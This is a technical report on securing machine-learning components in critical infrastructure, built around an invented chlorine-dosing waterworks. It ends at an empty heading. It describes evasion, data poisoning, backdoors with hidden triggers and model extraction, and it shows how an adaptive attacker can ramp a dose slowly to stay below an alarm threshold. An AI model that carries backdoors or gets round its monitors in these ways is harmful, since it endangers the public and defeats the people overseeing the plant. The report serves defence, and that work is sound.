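# Security controls for high-risk AI components in critical systems

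## Learning-enabled components in critical systems and how they are attacked

A critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or cut off a service that a town depends on. Examples include waterworks, power grids, vehicles and aircraft. The computers and networks that monitor or drive the physical equipment in such a system are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to the office IT that handles email and billing. OT relies heavily on the programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. In AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), Saman Zonouz, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgia Tech, compares the PLC to the controller in a home thermostat. A PLC in a water plant may do nothing but dispense the right amount of chlorine.

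Engineers traditionally wrote the logic of critical systems by hand, but some of it now comes from models trained on data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on aircraft, defines a learning-enabled component as one or more trained models in hardware or software, together with the supporting routines that usually prepare the models' inputs and process their outputs. Because the component includes these routines, an attacker can change its behaviour without altering the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), for example by editing the code that rescales a sensor reading.

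Water treatment already uses such components. K-water, South Korea's public water corporation, finished a pilot at its Hwaseong plant in April 2022, and K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a plan to extend the system to 43 plants by the end of 2024. The trade publication Aquatech reports that AI controls all eight processes at Hwaseong, including chlorine injection. It also quotes an award citation that credits the technology with a 19% cut in chemical use, though an award citation is a source to treat with some caution. Researchers are also working on chlorination control. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes a 2025 competition on the problem, where successful entries ranged from hand-written rules to deep reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

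### A water works that doses chlorine

As an invented example, a water works treats 500 cubic metres of water an hour. A trained model reads the flow, turbidity (cloudiness), temperature and residual chlorine (the chlorine left after some has reacted) once a minute. The model uses these readings to propose a chlorine dose, normally 1.2 milligrams per litre. A PLC multiplies the dose by the flow to set the pump, which adds 10 grams of chlorine a minute at the normal dose. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and far too much makes the water unsafe to drink. An operator watches the readings, the proposed doses and the pump on a screen and can step in. The works retrains the model on stored readings twice a year.

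Engineers commonly describe such a site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels, from the physical process to the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives examples of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight other agencies from the US and six other countries.

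| Purdue level | What sits there | An AI use that CISA gives | In the invented works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | The devices supply data for training models | Four sensors and the chlorine pump |
| 1: local control | PLCs and similar controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies or help hold a safe state | The PLC that drives the pump |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control systems and operator screens | Models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble | The dosing model and the operator's screen |
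| 3: site operations | Historians (databases of past readings) and other site-wide systems | Models that predict when equipment will need maintenance | The historian and the machine that retrains the model |
| 4 and 5: business network | Corporate IT | Language models and AI agents that improve business processes | Billing and reports, with no part in dosing |

The levels also help engineers decide how to divide a network into zones and which conduits to allow between them. The dosing model is hard to reconcile with CISA's advice that operators limit active control of OT by AI without a human in the loop. The model makes 1,440 proposals a day, and no operator will approve them one by one, so in practice the PLC carries out each proposal unless somebody intervenes.

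### One proposal, from sensor to pump

An attack can begin with the water itself, because that is where a proposal begins. Someone who gets to a sampling point can make the water around the chlorine probe differ from the water in the main. This changes the physical quantity that the probe measures, while every electronic message after that is still genuine.

The sensor then sends its reading over the network, where an attacker can alter the message. The flow reading is especially important because both the model and the PLC use it. Suppose the flow message reads 1,000 cubic metres an hour when the true figure is 500. The model may still propose 1.2 mg/L, so someone who inspected only its proposals would find nothing wrong. But the PLC doubles the pump rate to 20 grams a minute, and the water receives 2.4 mg/L.

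An attack on the model may have taken place months earlier. The model's weights were trained on data from the historian, so anyone who changed those records also influenced today's proposal. An intruder could also swap the model file that stores the weights, either on the server or at the supplier before delivery. The server copies this file into memory at start-up, and an attacker who controls the server can change the weights there while the file on disk stays correct.

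The finished proposal travels to the PLC as an output message, and an attacker can change 1.2 to 3.0 in transit without any knowledge of machine learning. The operator's screen is the last point of attack. A false display can hide any of the earlier changes or prompt a careful operator to "correct" a dose that was right.

Recent attacks on American water utilities suggest which of these routes attackers take. According to CISA, as reported in TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* (2026), attackers targeted PLCs that utilities had left reachable from the internet. They changed passwords to lock operators out and changed network addresses to cut the devices off. Some communities received boil-water notices. In Minnesota, where attackers tried at least 30 municipal systems on July 26 and 27, utilities shut down the control computers and sent staff to run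 the equipment by hand, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* (2026). Mondaq's legal briefing *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) describes a more worrying pattern from a broader CISA advisory, in which attackers modified PLC logic, manipulated the data on operators' displays and disabled shutdown and alarm logic without alerting the operators.

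None of these accounts mentions an attack on a trained model. An attacker who controls the PLC doesn't need to attack the model, and a facility that leaves its PLC exposed to the internet would gain little from hardening the model behind it. The case for protecting the model depends on what attackers do once easier attacks are blocked, and on how much harm a wrong output can do, which risk levels grade.

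### What a learned model changes

As CISA points out, access control, auditing and encryption still apply to AI systems. However, defenders can learn less from inspecting an AI system than from inspecting conventional software.

A reviewer can read a PLC's program and find the line that limits the pump, but a model's weights contain no such line. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify what counts as correct behaviour. Nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete, and safety between the training examples depends on the model interpolating smoothly. The usual checks, such as code analysis and tracing code back to requirements, may therefore not be enough.

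How much this matters depends on how many inputs the model has. If the dosing model has only four, an engineer can try 50 values of each, run all 6.25 million combinations and plot the proposals. If it instead reads the past hour of measurements, it has 240 inputs, and there are far too many combinations to run. Even a complete plot shows only what the model proposes, and somebody still has to judge whether each proposal is right.

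The second change is that a trained model can give a wrong output even when every input reading has the correct format and lies within its normal range. Many attacks on ordinary software rely on malformed data, such as a message that is too long, which a careful program can reject. A model can also give a wrong output without an attacker. The National Academies describe one cause, distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the training data and the conditions after deployment. A storm that brings cloudier water than the historian has recorded could make the proposed dose wrong, just as an attack might, and the operator will probably suspect the weather first.

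Retraining also makes unintended changes to a model harder to spot. Agogino and colleagues concentrate on static models, whose weights stay fixed in service. To change the behaviour, engineers train a new static model and replace the old one. CISA recommends regular updates because models lose accuracy as the process around them changes. At the invented works, legitimate updates therefore change the model file and slightly alter the doses twice a year. A reviewer can check an ordinary software update by comparing the old and new code line by line, but retraining may change nearly every weight, and comparing the weights doesn't show which changes were intended.

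### Evasion, poisoning, backdoors and model theft

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the standard vocabulary for attacks on models. It does not cover conventional attacks on the surrounding platform, such as rewriting the output message or the operator's screen, which it leaves to conventional security.

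In an evasion attack, the attacker gives a deployed model an adversarial input, which is an input modified, often only slightly, to make the output wrong. The model itself is unchanged. An attacker with full access to the model can calculate how small changes to each input affect the output, and use this gradient to find changes that lead to the wrong answer. Without that access, an attacker can submit inputs and study the outputs; recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries against a classifier. At one proposal a minute, 1,000 queries to the dosing model would take nearly 17 hours, and the pump would be acting on the results in full view of the operator.

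Most of this research used images, where an attacker can adjust thousands of pixels, whereas a component that takes four physical readings gives an attacker far fewer options. Vassilev and colleagues report that techniques developed for images produced inputs that could not occur in reality when applied to domains with strict constraints, such as network traffic. Real attackers also seem to prefer simpler methods. In one study of a commercial phishing-page detector, researchers found 100 adversarial inputs among 4,600 samples that had left the detector uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of running an optimisation.

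In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the training process so that the finished model misbehaves, either generally or only on chosen inputs. Vassilev and colleagues consider these attacks hard to mount in practice because they require some control over training. The documented cases involve models that kept learning from data supplied by outsiders: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal.

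Industrial systems have a similar weakness. Operators often retrain attack detectors on recent plant data because the signals drift over time. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, so that the retrained detector misses the real attack. The invented works is exposed in the same way. It learns only from its own sensors, but anyone who can alter sensor messages for a few months can alter the training data without breaking into the historian.

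A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the resulting classifier put any image with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. To plant a backdoor through data, an attacker must be able to influence both the training data and the later inputs. An attacker can also plant one through the training code, the model's parameters or a supplier. For the dosing model, the trigger might be a rare combination of temperature and turbidity, and the model would still propose a sensible 1.2 mg/L on every ordinary test day.

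Model theft, which NIST calls model extraction, means obtaining a model's architecture or weights, for instance by querying it many times or by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of the hardware. It appears that queries cannot produce an exact copy, but an approximate one can be good enough to attack with. An attacker would steal a dosing model mainly to prepare attacks, since the model has little commercial value. The attacker can search for adversarial inputs on the copy, without the 17-hour wait or an operator watching, and then try them on the original, since inputs that fool one model often fool a similar one.

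### What the attacker knows

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what the normal interface reveals. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. This is a strong assumption, which researchers make mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the weights, or data that resemble the training data. Someone who had worked at another plant with the same vendor's product would have roughly this much knowledge.

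An adaptive attacker knows which controls are in place and designs the attack around them. NIST's taxonomy counts knowledge of the controls as part of white-box knowledge, but for a plant it helps to treat the two separately, since an attacker may know the controls and nothing about the model. Suppose an alarm at the works sounds whenever the proposed dose changes by more than 0.2 mg/L in a minute, and the attacker has read this in a stolen manual. The attacker can then raise the dose in the output message by 0.05 mg/L a minute, taking it from 1.2 to 2.4 mg/L in 24 minutes without triggering that alarm.

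Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated 13 defences by designing attacks for each one. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attackers but failed against stronger ones. Good test results against an attacker who does not know about a control are therefore weak evidence that it will stop an informed attacker.

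### Hashes, message authentication codes and signatures

Several controls against tampering depend on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a hash. If an attacker changes one weight in the model file, the hash changes completely, and for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so if an attacker replaces both the file and the hash stored beside it, the two will still match.

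A message authentication code (MAC) adds a secret key that the sensor shares with the PLC. The sensor computes a short code from its reading and the key; the PLC repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Without the key, an attacker cannot produce a valid code for an altered reading. The attacker can still record an old message and resend it, so practical schemes put a counter or a timestamp inside the message. Because both ends hold the same key, a MAC cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote the message.

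A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The developer signs the model file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A supplier can therefore send the same signed model to a hundred waterworks without trusting any of them with the signing key. Signatures generally take more computation than MACs, which can matter on a small field device that sends a reading every second.

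These tools can show that data came from a key holder and arrived unchanged, but not that the data were correct to begin with. A chlorine probe sitting in altered water will send a false reading with a valid MAC. If a developer unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data and signs the model, the signature will be valid even though the model contains a backdoor.

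## Grading a component's risk and choosing its controls

A water company should grade the risk of each AI component before choosing its controls. A model that forecasts the electricity bill can be wrong for weeks without hurting anyone, so it does not need as much protection as one that sets a chemical dose. The grade depends mainly on how much harm a wrong output can do, how much authority the component has over equipment, how exposed it is to inputs that outsiders can influence, and whether an independent check can catch an error in time.

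### What makes a component high-risk

The possible harm depends on the equipment as well as the model. Suppose the chlorine pump at the hypothetical waterworks can deliver at most 50 grams a minute. At normal flow, the highest possible dose is then 6 mg/L, five times the usual dose, whatever the model proposes. The pump's limit does not stop the dose from falling to zero. The possible harm also depends on how soon the water reaches customers. If treated water spends two hours in a tank before it reaches the first house, staff have two hours to find the error and close the outlet.

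Engineers should grade a component's risk by the worst output that the equipment can carry out, because an attacker will look for it. CISA's fictional assessment of a model that predicts generator failures lists only the risk that staff replace equipment too early. An attacker would more likely want the model to miss a failing generator.

A component's authority can range from advising a person, to setting targets that a controller pursues within its own limits, to acting alone. CISA distinguishes passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through the plant's normal change-approval procedure, from active ones, which directly influence control. It urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA also thinks large language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, since they can produce plausible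 but false information.

Exposure covers everyone who can affect what the component reads during training or operation. A car's camera reads road signs that any passer-by can paint over, so its exposure is high. The dosing model reads four sensors on a fenced site. Its exposure is lower, but it would rise if a supplier gained remote access to the server.

An independent check can limit the damage from an error, regardless of what caused it. A second chlorine probe downstream, with its own wiring to an alarm, could reveal an overdose even if an attacker controlled the model's server. But if the alarm uses the same probe as the model, altered water around that probe will give both a false reading.

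It is more sensible to let harm set the starting grade than to average these four factors, since low exposure doesn't make a possible mass poisoning acceptable. The grade should then be lowered only for limits on authority or independent checks that would still work if an attacker took over the component. Low exposure is a weaker reason to lower it because it can disappear when somebody connects a new device.

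Researchers have tried to quantify such judgements. In *RMF*, Schröder and Breier (2024) measured a backdoor attack on a classifier of German street signs. Poisoning half of the training images cut accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes, including training, on a desktop computer. They found no way to combine steps, time and computing resources into a single measure of the attacker's effort, so an assessor has to interpret each separately. The fall in accuracy is also a poor measure of danger, because a classifier with 6% accuracy would fail testing, whereas one with a backdoor that made it misread one sign at one junction could pass and kill someone.

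*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) scores how feasible an attack is separately from its impact. An assessor rates each security control from 0 to 3 using evidence such as configuration files and build logs. Fixed rules then convert the ratings into a feasibility level for each technique in MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

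Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source projects, raising a chosen set of control ratings to 3 and recalculating. The combined score for one project, KServe, fell from 198 to 184, but its worst-case risk stayed the same because some techniques depended on controls outside the chosen set. The fall is weak evidence of better security because, under the framework's rules, a higher rating can never make an attack more feasible, and the recalculation involved no attacks. The unchanged worst case is more informative because an attacker needs only one feasible technique, so a plant can improve many controls and remain just as vulnerable. The framework also leaves out attackers who adapt their strategy.

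### The dosing model as adviser and as controller

Suppose first that the works uses the dosing model only for advice. The model proposes a dose every two hours, so the operator gets 12 proposals a day instead of 1,440. The operator compares each one with the readings and types a dose into the PLC, which has no network connection to the model's server. A wrong dose could do as much harm as before, but a person checks each proposal first, so a medium grade seems reasonable.

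That grade depends on the operator checking each proposal. CISA warns that people who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI missed, and may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. After six months the operator will have seen about 2,200 proposals. If nearly all of them were good, the operator will probably accept the next one without much thought, and the adviser will in effect be a controller that acts with a delay. The works could test for this by occasionally inserting a wrong proposal, under supervision, and recording whether the operator rejects it.

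Now suppose the server sends a dose to the PLC every minute and the PLC carries it out without anyone's approval. The model, sensors and pump are the same, but the gradual attack described earlier could double the dose in 24 minutes, long before the advisory version would have proposed its next dose. The closed-loop version should have a high risk grade unless an independent mechanism can overrule it. If one can, the works should protect that mechanism as heavily as it would otherwise have protected the model.

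The model file could be identical in both cases, so a supplier cannot determine the grade before delivery. The works can also change the grade by accident. If one setting switches the PLC from manual to automatic dosing, changing that setting moves the component from medium to high risk.

### Security levels and requirements in IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems. Under it, engineers divide a plant into zones of equipment with similar security needs, joined by conduits that carry traffic between them. They then give each zone a target security level (SL), defined by the kind of attacker it should withstand:

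- **SL 1:** casual or accidental violations, such as a contractor plugging a laptop into the wrong port.
- **SL 2:** deliberate attacks by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- **SL 3:** sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and moderate motivation.
- **SL 4:** sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, knowledge of industrial control systems and high motivation.

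These levels measure the attacker's capability, whereas the grade above starts from harm. A risk assessment has to connect the two, because zones that can do more harm should withstand more capable attackers. SL 2 might be suitable for the advisory model and SL 3 for the closed-loop model. The intruders who modified PLC logic and falsified operators' displays at American utilities seem to have had the industrial knowledge that SL 3 assumes, so SL 3 is a realistic target for a water utility.

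IEC 62443 also distinguishes the target level from the level a product can support and the level the installed system achieves. A PLC capable of SL 3 achieves much less if the installer leaves its default password in place.

Part 3-3 of the series, published in 2013, groups the technical requirements under seven foundational requirements and sets stricter demands at higher levels. Engineers can choose a different level for each foundational requirement. The works might choose SL 3 for system integrity and SL 1 for data confidentiality, because chlorine readings need little secrecy. However, CISA warns that attackers can use centralised operational data to plan more targeted damage. That risk would justify at least SL 2 for the historian.

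| Foundational requirement | Controls that serve it | Example at the invented works | Gap for a learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | Authentication of people, devices and software | The PLC verifies that a dose came from the model's server | The genuine server may run a backdoored model |
| Use control | Authorisation | The server may write a dose but not change the PLC's program | A harmful dose may be within the server's permissions |
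| System integrity | Integrity checks, protected messages and input validation | The server checks the model file before loading it | The approved file may come from poisoned data |
| Data confidentiality | Encryption and limits on access | Only the retraining machine and named staff can read the historian | An attacker may copy the model through its outputs |
| Restricted data flow | Segmentation | One conduit carries doses to the PLC | That conduit still has to carry the model's mistakes |
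| Timely response to events | Logging, anomaly detection and alarms | An alarm reports an unexpected chlorine reading | Engineers must decide what counts as abnormal for the model |
| Resource availability | Backups, recovery and fallback | Dosing continues if the server fails | The server may keep running while its model gives wrong doses |

This scheme only partly covers independent safety monitors. IEC 62443 requires a controller to be able to set its outputs to a predetermined state when an attack prevents normal operation, but separate functional-safety standards, such as IEC 61511 for the process industries, cover the design of protective systems.

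The gaps in the last column arise because the requirements are based on the assumption that approved software will keep doing what engineers approved if it is protected from tampering. Part 3-3 requires a system to validate the syntax and content of its inputs, but valid readings can still lead a model to a wrong dose. It also has no specific requirement on where training data came from, how accurate the model must be on data it wasn't trained on, how to look for a backdoor, or who should approve a retrained model. A works could therefore meet every requirement at SL 4 and still run a poisoned model. An assessor could stretch the general rule on information integrity to cover training records, but another might not.

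CISA finds that AI standards are "broadly aligned" to deploying AI in IT environments, so they offer little guidance on industrial equipment such as pumps. A plant with a learned controller therefore has to combine them with industrial standards, which contain little about trained models.

### NIST's control overlays

NIST maintains a general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. Its companion, SP 800-53B, selects baselines from the catalogue for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An overlay adapts these controls to a particular technology. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an organisation can select controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities.

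In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of an overlay for predictive AI, which learns from past data to predict outcomes. NIST assumes that the system has moderate impact and that the organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline. It then maps the attacks in its taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls, identifies which of them the baseline already includes, and tailors the selected controls to predictive AI. Tailoring may change a requirement, set a value or add guidance on how an ordinary control applies to a model.

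The moderate baseline includes AC-6, least privilege. NIST's draft guidance applies this control to models, services and training pipelines as well as people, and suggests giving each its own identity. At the invented works, the retraining machine would have its own account, which could read the data historian but not command the pump.

SC-7(10), an enhancement of SC-7 (boundary protection) that prevents exfiltration, is outside the moderate baseline, but NIST would add it to make model theft harder. Blocking large downloads would not be enough at a plant, because anyone who can read the historian may be able to train a rough copy of the model from the stored inputs and doses.

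SI-4(2) requires automated tools that analyse activity in near real time. It is in the baseline, and NIST extends it to attempts to poison or evade a model or extract information from it. But the draft formally links this control only to model extraction, which suggests that the mapping needs more work.

SI-7 covers the integrity of software, firmware and information, so checks on model weights clearly belong under it. So far, NIST has only listed SI-7 and SI-17 (fail-safe procedures) among the controls it proposes to include, without any AI-specific guidance.

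The moderate baseline is a doubtful starting point for the closed-loop dosing model. Under FIPS 199, the federal standard behind these categories, moderate impact can include significant harm to people, but loss of life or life-threatening injuries count as high impact. NIST's assumption fits its own two examples better because neither model directly controls equipment that could poison people. One uses sensor data to predict equipment failures and automate maintenance orders, and the other screens job applicants.

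There is a practical case for starting from the moderate baseline, since it gives many organisations a common set of controls and those with more dangerous systems can add to it. NIST has asked for alternatives and intends to revisit the assumption. But a plant that followed the current draft could leave out protections in the high baseline, such as SC-24, which requires a system to fail in a known state.

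The high baseline would need changes too. It includes SI-7(5), an automatic response to integrity violations that can include shutting the system down. At a water works, that could stop chlorination while water continued to flow. A better starting point for the closed-loop model is the high baseline combined with NIST's operational technology overlay in SP 800-82, with the AI-specific controls added afterwards. The moderate baseline is easier to defend for the advisory model.

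Every version also assumes that the organisation already has a working security programme. The draft can include an enhancement such as SC-7(10) without its base control because it assumes the base control is already in place.

NIST's timetable has slipped. It first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, NIST moved the target to the third quarter of that fiscal year, April to June 2026, with the whole series due in 2027. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on October 20, 2026 and lists no draft newer than the January outline.

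The same update announced that NIST had renamed the project to comply with an executive order of September 29, which requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The older documents keep their wording. The overlays still cover ordinary predictive models like the one at the invented works.

### The EU AI Act and the ETSI baseline

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Providers can use backups and fail-safe plans to achieve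 robustness. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so its requirements depend largely on what counts as "appropriate".

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It is unclear whether the dosing model is a safety component. The 2024 text defines one partly as a component whose failure endangers health or property, which seems to describe the closed-loop model. But an explanatory recital describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that protect people or equipment and are not necessary for the system to function. A works might argue that its dosing controller doesn't fit that description because it is necessary. The advisory model is more likely to avoid the high-risk classification, because the Act also exempts some listed systems that do only preparatory or narrow procedural tasks.

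The EU's duties for high-risk AI do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved their start to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as water supply, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU is to take the article's requirements into account when it writes rules under the laws for those sectors.

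A company that wants more detail than Article 15 provides can turn to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). In April 2025, ETSI published a technical specification, TS 104 223. SecurityBrief UK's *ETSI sets global baseline for AI cyber security with new standard* (2025) describes it as 13 principles that expand into 72 trackable requirements. Its successor, European Standard EN 304 223, followed in December. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) keeps the 13 principles and arranges them in five phases, from design to end of life. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw conflicting standards.

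Some of ETSI's provisions would directly help the invented works. Organisations must give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and must reassess security risks whenever a configuration option changes. The second rule would cover the switch from advice to automatic dosing. Developers must also publish hashes of model components they supply to others. Because the works retrains its own model, ETSI would treat it as both developer and operator, with the duties of each.

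"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Operators "shall" log system and user actions, and "should" analyse those logs for anomalies or poisoning. They "should" also be able to restore a known good state, and developers "should" treat a major update as a new model that needs fresh security tests. For a closed-loop component, the works would do well to treat these recommendations as requirements.

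ETSI's standard also illustrates CISA's point about IT. It requires developers to keep non-public training data only in training and development environments. The works cannot follow that rule literally, because it trains on readings from the historian, which operators need every day. It would have to give the retraining machine a separate, protected copy. Restoring a known good model also does not correct water that the bad model has already dosed. ETSI acknowledges that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems even after an organisation applies controls.

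### Choosing controls for the dosing model

The works uses the grade to decide how much to spend on each attack point and which to protect first. In the advisory version, the PLC receives no dose from the server, so an attacker's most direct route to the pump is the screen that displays the proposal. In the closed-loop version, the dose message and the limits inside the PLC should be protected first.

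| Attack point | Control that addresses it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Water around the chlorine probe | Comparison with other sensors and with a model of the process | Changes that keep all the readings consistent |
| Sensor message | Message authentication code with a counter or timestamp | A compromised sensor, or a stolen key |
| Training records in the historian | Restricted write access, records of origin and hashes | False readings that entered before anyone computed a hash |
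| Retraining or supplier's build process | Separate accounts, signed releases and tests of each new model | A backdoor whose trigger no test includes |
| Stored model file | Signature check before loading | A stolen signing key, or a harmful model signed in good faith |
| Weights in memory | Isolation of the server and repeated checks while the model runs | Changes between checks, or tampering with the checker |
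| Inputs to the model | Range checks and detection of abnormal inputs | Adversarial inputs that resemble normal readings |
| Dose message to the PLC | Authentication, narrow permissions and segmentation | A harmful dose from the genuine server |
| PLC program | Segmentation and authenticated program changes | An engineer's stolen account, or a flaw in the PLC |
| Operator's screen | A separate display connected to an independent probe | An operator who believes the false screen |
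| Copies of the model | Encryption, access limits and monitoring for exfiltration | An approximate copy trained on observed doses |
| Any point that leads to a dangerous dose | Safety monitor with its own sensor and authority over the pump | Harm within the monitor's limits, or an attack on the monitor |

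## Authentication of data, commands and machines

At the fictional waterworks, a false flow reading of 1,000 cubic metres an hour doubles the chlorine in the water while the model's proposals look normal. A message authentication code (MAC) can stop an attacker on the network from falsifying the reading, but it does not prevent some other attacks.

### One flow reading, step by step

When a technician installs the flow sensor, she loads the same random 128-bit key into the sensor and the PLC. Each device also keeps a counter, which stands at 8,041 after the last accepted message. The next reading goes through six steps:

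1. The sensor raises its counter to 8,042 and joins its own identifier, the reading (500) and the counter into one string.
2. The sensor computes a code from the string and the key.
3. It sends the reading, the counter and the code. Anyone on the network can still read them, because a MAC hides nothing.
4. The PLC checks that 8,042 is higher than the last counter it accepted.
5. The PLC computes its own code from the message and its copy of the key, and compares the two codes.
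6. If both checks pass, the PLC uses the reading and stores 8,042. Otherwise it discards the message and logs the failure.

An attacker who changes 500 to 1,000 cannot compute the matching code, so the message fails at step 5. Resending an old message fails at step 4. Putting a new counter on an old message fails at step 5, because the code covers the counter. The PLC must also keep its counter through a power cut, or an attacker could replay old messages after a restart.

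The counter lets the PLC check that messages arrive in order, but not that they are recent. If an attacker delays every message by ten minutes and delivers them in sequence, every counter is higher than the one before and every authentication code is correct, but the PLC is using flow readings from ten minutes ago. A timeout would detect the initial gap but not the steady delay that follows. To detect that delay, the PLC needs a timestamp inside each message and a clock that roughly agrees with the sensor's.

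An attacker who cannot forge messages can still corrupt them, and the PLC will then reject every reading. The works must therefore decide in advance how long the PLC may keep using the last good value.

### SecOC and the 24-bit code

Cars use a version of this scheme called Secure Onboard Communication (SecOC). It comes from AUTOSAR, a partnership of carmakers and suppliers that standardises vehicle software. The main difficulty is fitting the code into a message. The usual algorithm produces a 128-bit code, but a message on a classic CAN bus, the network that links a car's controllers, carries at most 64 bits of data.

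SecOC therefore sends only part of the code. In the first profile in AUTOSAR's specification, the sender computes the full 128-bit code but transmits only 24 bits of it, together with the lowest 8 bits of the counter. The receiver works out the rest of the counter from the last value it accepted. If the last value was 8,042, its low 8 bits were 106, so a message marked 107 must be number 8,043. If an attacker replays the message marked 106, the receiver uses the next counter value with those low bits, which is 8,298. The sender computed the code for 8,042, so the check fails.

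A blind guess at a 24-bit authentication code has about a 1 in 16.8 million (2^-24) chance of success. An attacker who sends 100 guesses a second would need about 47 hours on average to succeed. If the genuine sender transmits every 10 milliseconds, its next message would replace the forged one within 10 milliseconds. A forged steering angle would probably do little in that time, but a single forged command to unlock the doors may be enough for a thief.

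NIST's standard for this type of code, SP 800-38B, ties the number of failures a receiver should tolerate to the length of the code. The length in bits should be at least log₂(*N*/*R*), where *N* is the number of failed checks allowed before the key is retired and *R* is the acceptable risk of a forgery. With 24 bits and an acceptable risk of one in a million, *N* is 16. The standard also suggests at least 64 bits for most applications and calls for a careful risk analysis of anything shorter. But if a receiver retires its key after 16 failures, an attacker can easily cut it off by sending that many bad messages. Logging the failures and limiting the rate of attempts seems a better compromise for a car in motion.

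A third AUTOSAR profile, from the Japanese industry body JASPAR, uses the same 32 bits to send 28 bits of the code and 4 of the counter. A blind guess then succeeds once in about 268 million attempts, but the receiver's counter falls out of sync after fewer missed messages.

### What authentication costs

The 32 extra bits take half of the data space in a classic CAN message, but only about 6% on CAN FD, a newer version that carries up to 64 bytes. The overhead is greater on old serial lines in industrial plants. A reply in Modbus, a common industrial protocol, takes 7 bytes to carry one reading. Adding a 4-byte counter and a full 16-byte code lengthens it to 27 bytes and raises the transmission time on a 9,600-bit-per-second line from 8 to about 31 milliseconds.

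A delay of 23 milliseconds would not matter in a system that doses chlorine once a minute, but it would be far too long in an electrical substation, where a command to open a breaker may have to arrive within about 4 milliseconds. The first edition of IEC 62351-6, the security standard for such messages, specified public-key signatures, which small processors struggled to compute in time. The 2020 edition uses message authentication codes (MACs) instead.

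Managing the keys is usually the harder problem. Whoever replaces a failed sensor, even in the middle of the night, needs a way to load a new key, but a plant that keeps its keys in a spreadsheet for this purpose gives attackers a new target. Key management is harder still for groups of devices. If several controllers in a car use the same shared key to check a message, any of them can forge messages from the sender. The entertainment unit should therefore never hold the key for brake messages, because an attacker who compromised the unit could forge them.

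Much OT equipment cannot authenticate messages. Modbus dates from 1979, when the devices on a line sat in one building and nobody outside could reach them. Its messages have an error-detecting checksum but no field for a MAC, and an ordinary Modbus device executes any well-formed command it receives. Secure versions of Modbus and other industrial protocols exist, but both ends must support them. A controller bought fifteen years ago may have neither the memory for the code nor a supplier willing to write it. Plants keep controllers for decades because replacing one means stopping the process.

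A plant can put a small gateway in front of an old device to add and check authentication codes for it. This protects traffic across the site, but not on the last metre of cable between the gateway and the device. This is often tolerable if the cable is inside a locked cabinet.

### The July 2026 attacks on Minnesota's water systems

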